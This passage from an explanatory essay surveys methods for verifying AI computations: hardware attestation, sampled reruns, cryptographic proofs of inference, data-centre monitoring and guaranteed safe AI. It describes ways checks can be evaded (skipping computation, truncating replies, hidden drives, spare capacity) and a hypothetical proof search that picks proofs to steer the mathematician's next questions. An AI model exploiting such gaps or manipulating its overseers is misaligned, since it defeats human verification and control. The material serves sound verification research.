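4. The mathematician's computer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the approved ones.
5. If they match, it releases the theorem in a form that only the approved program can decrypt.

Confidential computing combines attestation with an enclave, a protected area whose memory even the operating system cannot read. This lets a company run its model on somebody else's server without revealing the weights to the server's owner, and lets users send data that neither the company nor the owner can read. AI models also need graphics processors, some of which, such as NVIDIA's H100, have their own enclaves. If a graphics processor has no enclave, engineers have to attach it to one on the main chip.

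The enclave's privacy is partly a drawback for a certifier, because the hardware turns off debugging inside the enclave and nobody can watch the program for unexpected behavior. The hashes show which program started, but an attacker could exploit a bug to take over that program without changing the hashes. Side channels may also remain.

The signature is only as trustworthy as the hardware maker's keys, firmware and defences. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the signature moves trust to the chip vendor instead of removing the need for it. A mathematician may accept trusting the vendor, but rival governments probably would not. Cankaya notes in a MIRI working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, that arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and have succeeded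 only with extremely simple chips.

### Recomputing a sample

Cankaya's design relies mainly on rerunning some of the work. Devices on the data centre's cables send an inspector hashes of the traffic while the owner keeps the data, as in the gateway described by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues. Isolated computers inside the data centre later rerun a random sample of the work and compare the results.

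If a fraction p of the work is false and the inspector checks n random samples, the chance of finding at least one false result is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

provided that the check always recognises a false result. If 1% of the work is false, 300 samples will expose it with a probability of about 95%. If only 0.1% is false, the same confidence takes about 3,000 samples. These numbers do not depend on how much work the data centre does in total, so checking a large one need not cost more than checking a small one.

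An exact comparison requires the rerun to round every number as the original did. The owner therefore records the weights, processor type, software versions, batch sizes and how the model was divided among the processors. Cankaya proposes at least three separate groups of computers, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspector and one by a third party. A result leaves the room only if all three agree.

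The processors fast enough to rerun a large model are too complicated to trust fully. A small, simple device therefore gives them the inputs but withholds the answer the owner claimed, so a compromised processor can match that answer only by doing the calculation.

Checks that require less computation accept small differences. Ong's *TOPLOC* describes a fingerprint of a model's internal numbers that takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for storing the numbers directly. The method made no errors in its developers' tests. But Song notes that such checks need the model's weights, the full text it received and the random seed. Customers of a company that keeps its model secret have none of these.

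### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof lets someone check a calculation without repeating it or trusting the computer that did it. Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, and a classic method by Rūsiņš Freivalds shows why checking can be cheaper than computing. Suppose that a server claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and columns. The checker picks a random column of numbers r and tests whether

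A(Br) = Cr.

The full multiplication takes about a billion steps by the ordinary method, and this test takes about three million. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime p and C is wrong, the test passes with probability at most 1/p, which is about one in two billion for a 31-bit prime.

Proof systems for language models use more elaborate tests of this kind. The server first commits to the weights and all the intermediate results, so it cannot change them later, and then answers random questions about them. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains a danger of working modulo a prime. Modulo 7, for example, 3 and 10 are the same number, so a dishonest server might swap one for the other and still satisfy every equation. To prevent this, *Sable* also proves limits on the size of the numbers.

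Such proofs used to be very slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that general proof systems typically take at least 1,000 times as long as the calculation itself. It puts the time zkLLM (2024) needs to prove one inference by a 13-billion-parameter model at around 15 minutes. Cankaya gives the measured time as 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens. Newer systems are much faster, and FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, covers a far larger model.

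| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama, 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | One A100 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 44 | One RTX PRO 6000 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | 111 | One H100 |

The table does not compare the methods alone, because the processors differ and FlashProve's model uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens, 41 to 50 times as long as generating them, at a cost of about 6.4 cents. One processor core can check Sable's proofs in under a minute. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve.

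Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a way for users to check which model answered them, and as a possible tool for verifying agreements on the pace of AI development. Unlike Sable's proofs, FlashProve's hide the weights. But by default a FlashProve proof covers only the model's single most likely next token. It does not check random sampling, and if the server cuts a reply short, the shortened reply still passes. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices, and fixes the seed in advance, so a server cannot generate several answers and choose among them by their effects. Training may still have made the model more likely to give certain answers.

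The proofs also leave a gap between model and machine, because they work with whole numbers, whereas language models normally use rounded fractions. Solberg's whole-number version of the Qwen model chooses the same most likely token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. For two other models, the whole-number versions score about as well as the originals on two standard tests. A certificate would apply only to the whole-number version, so the company would have to run that version for its customers.

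Song tries to avoid this by checking randomly chosen points in the ordinary calculation, allowing a margin for rounding. This weakens the guarantee, because at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation in a category, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, and still pass every time. Anchuri and colleagues check a few random paths through the network, which cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds. Their method is meant to detect a model that behaves very differently from the approved one, and they only conjecture that forging a convincing record is hard.

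Fully proving a small sample of requests can already support useful claims about a large data centre. Cankaya considers one with 200,000 processors that handles 17 billion requests a day. At zkLLM's speed, 100 processors could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If no proof failed, an inspector could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. That could still include nearly 4.8 million requests a day. This may be acceptable for detecting secret large-scale use, but not for certifying that a program never acts on its environment.

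### What else was running?

All these methods show that a given function was computed or that a given program started, but they do not rule out other activity alongside it. Song states that cryptographic proofs show that the provider has a valid record of the computation, but not which processor did what. A server could produce a valid proof of the approved inference and use its spare capacity to train another model. Likewise, the proof search could return exactly the answer its code specifies while something else on the server sends messages.

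Attestation covers a little more, because the hashes can include everything that starts inside the enclave. It does not cover other programs on the same server or a hidden device in the next rack.

Cankaya's design is intended to fill this gap by monitoring the whole data centre. It assumes that the monitored machines can communicate only through cables that the inspector can tap, which is effect exclusivity applied to a building instead of a program. Three supporting measures are meant to expose hidden work.

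Resource accounting compares the work a data centre has declared with the work its processors could have done. If a group of processors could generate a million tokens in an hour but the owner declares only 600,000, the owner would have to explain the missing 400,000. Exact reruns help, because patterns of rounding reveal how many requests the processors handled together and how they divided the model. Resource accounting is the least developed part of the design, and Cankaya gives only a short sketch of it, without a measured error rate.

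Memory wiping is meant to remove hidden programs and data. The inspector fills the machines' memory with incompressible random data, then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations. If a machine kept something else in its memory, it would have to fetch some of the answers from elsewhere, which takes longer. Reading local memory takes roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes 1,000 to 2,000. Wiping the working memory of a large group of processors would take tens of minutes, and wiping its built-in drives would take hours. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that this timing can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's over a network. A wipe also cannot show what the machine did beforehand.

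To monitor the building, inspectors record who enters and which machines they touch, and sensors detect radio signals and sound. MIRI also suggests opening randomly chosen servers to look for undeclared drives, which could preserve data through a wipe, and comparing X-rays of components with those of known good ones. Some inspections might destroy the hardware.

Even a genuine mismatch may not prove cheating, since a cosmic ray or a software bug can also cause one. Cheating becomes easy to hide if inspectors excuse too many mismatches, but the agreement will soon collapse if they treat every one as a violation. Cankaya does not specify how to investigate them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about computations in data centres, but probably could after about five years of serious effort.

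### Extending the proof to the world

Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending formal guarantees from the machine to its effects. Their approach, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof that others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

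For the proof search, the world model would have to include the server, its cables and the mathematician. The specification might allow the answer to affect the mathematician's beliefs about the theorem, but forbid the search from choosing a proof because that proof leads to easier questions. The verifier would then cover influence through the answer, which no method for checking the machine covers.

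Critics doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the most worrying threats from AI involve systems, such as the human body, that are too complicated to model in enough detail. He argued that even with a good model, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. He added that a guarantee cannot simply come with software, because somebody has to inspect the physical system the guarantee applies to and keep inspecting it.

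Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model will be incomplete and uncertain. They argue that it needs to cover only what matters for the specification, and that it can leave uncertain matters open, so that a proof holds for every possibility the model allows. Monitors can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simpler, safer controller if the two diverge. In 2023, Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark instead proposed building hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets the hardware's rules. This would make the machine easier to model, but it would not help with modeling the people who use it.

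The reply about uncertainty works best for engineered environments. A model can allow a network to deliver messages in any order and still support a strong theorem. But if a model allowed the mathematician to react to a proof in any way, the verifier could rule out very little influence on the next question. A proof also can't show how likely its model is to match the real world. Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound for a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, but ε has to be estimated from observation. Murray and van Oorschot doubt that anyone can estimate such probabilities reliably for security without a lot of data, and an adversary may look for the cases where the model is wrong.

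### How AI has changed the cost of proofs

Li and colleagues estimate that it took ten person-years to verify about 9,000 lines of seL4, an effort that once made verifying most system software seem unrealistic. Language models now do much of this work. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer at the verification company Galois reports that Claude Code completed many complex proof steps alone but still needed a person to manage the project. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* notes that even experts often take ten times as long to formalise a proof as to write it by hand. Claude did most of the formalisation for Succinct's own cryptographic protocol, under human supervision.

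By September 2026, AI agents could work on a much larger scale. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, reports that a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and 13 million lines of Lean. The agents used a platform that divides a large proof into tasks and tracks the dependencies between them. Earlier attempts without the platform had failed.

The closest example to system software comes from Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*. They translated cryptographic code already in use from the programming language Rust into Lean and had AI systems prove it correct. Lean's kernel checks every proof, so a mistake by the AI cannot make a false theorem pass. Language models also wrote the proofs in Moon and Varshney's agent framework.

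None of these projects verified a kernel or hypervisor, so they do not show how much less work it would now take to verify a system like seL4. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests that the number of proof steps is no longer the main obstacle. System software is also hard to verify because people must first describe the hardware and decide what the software should do. Klaus and colleagues' work, for instance, still depends on trusting the specification and the translation from Rust.

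Proofs that are easy to produce will not necessarily cover the program that runs. According to Solberg, FlashProve's developers proved in Lean that its protocol is sound, but only tested the C++ and GPU code that implements it. AI could help prove that code correct too. It cannot prove that the memory chips in a particular server are free of the Rowhammer defect; somebody would have to test them.
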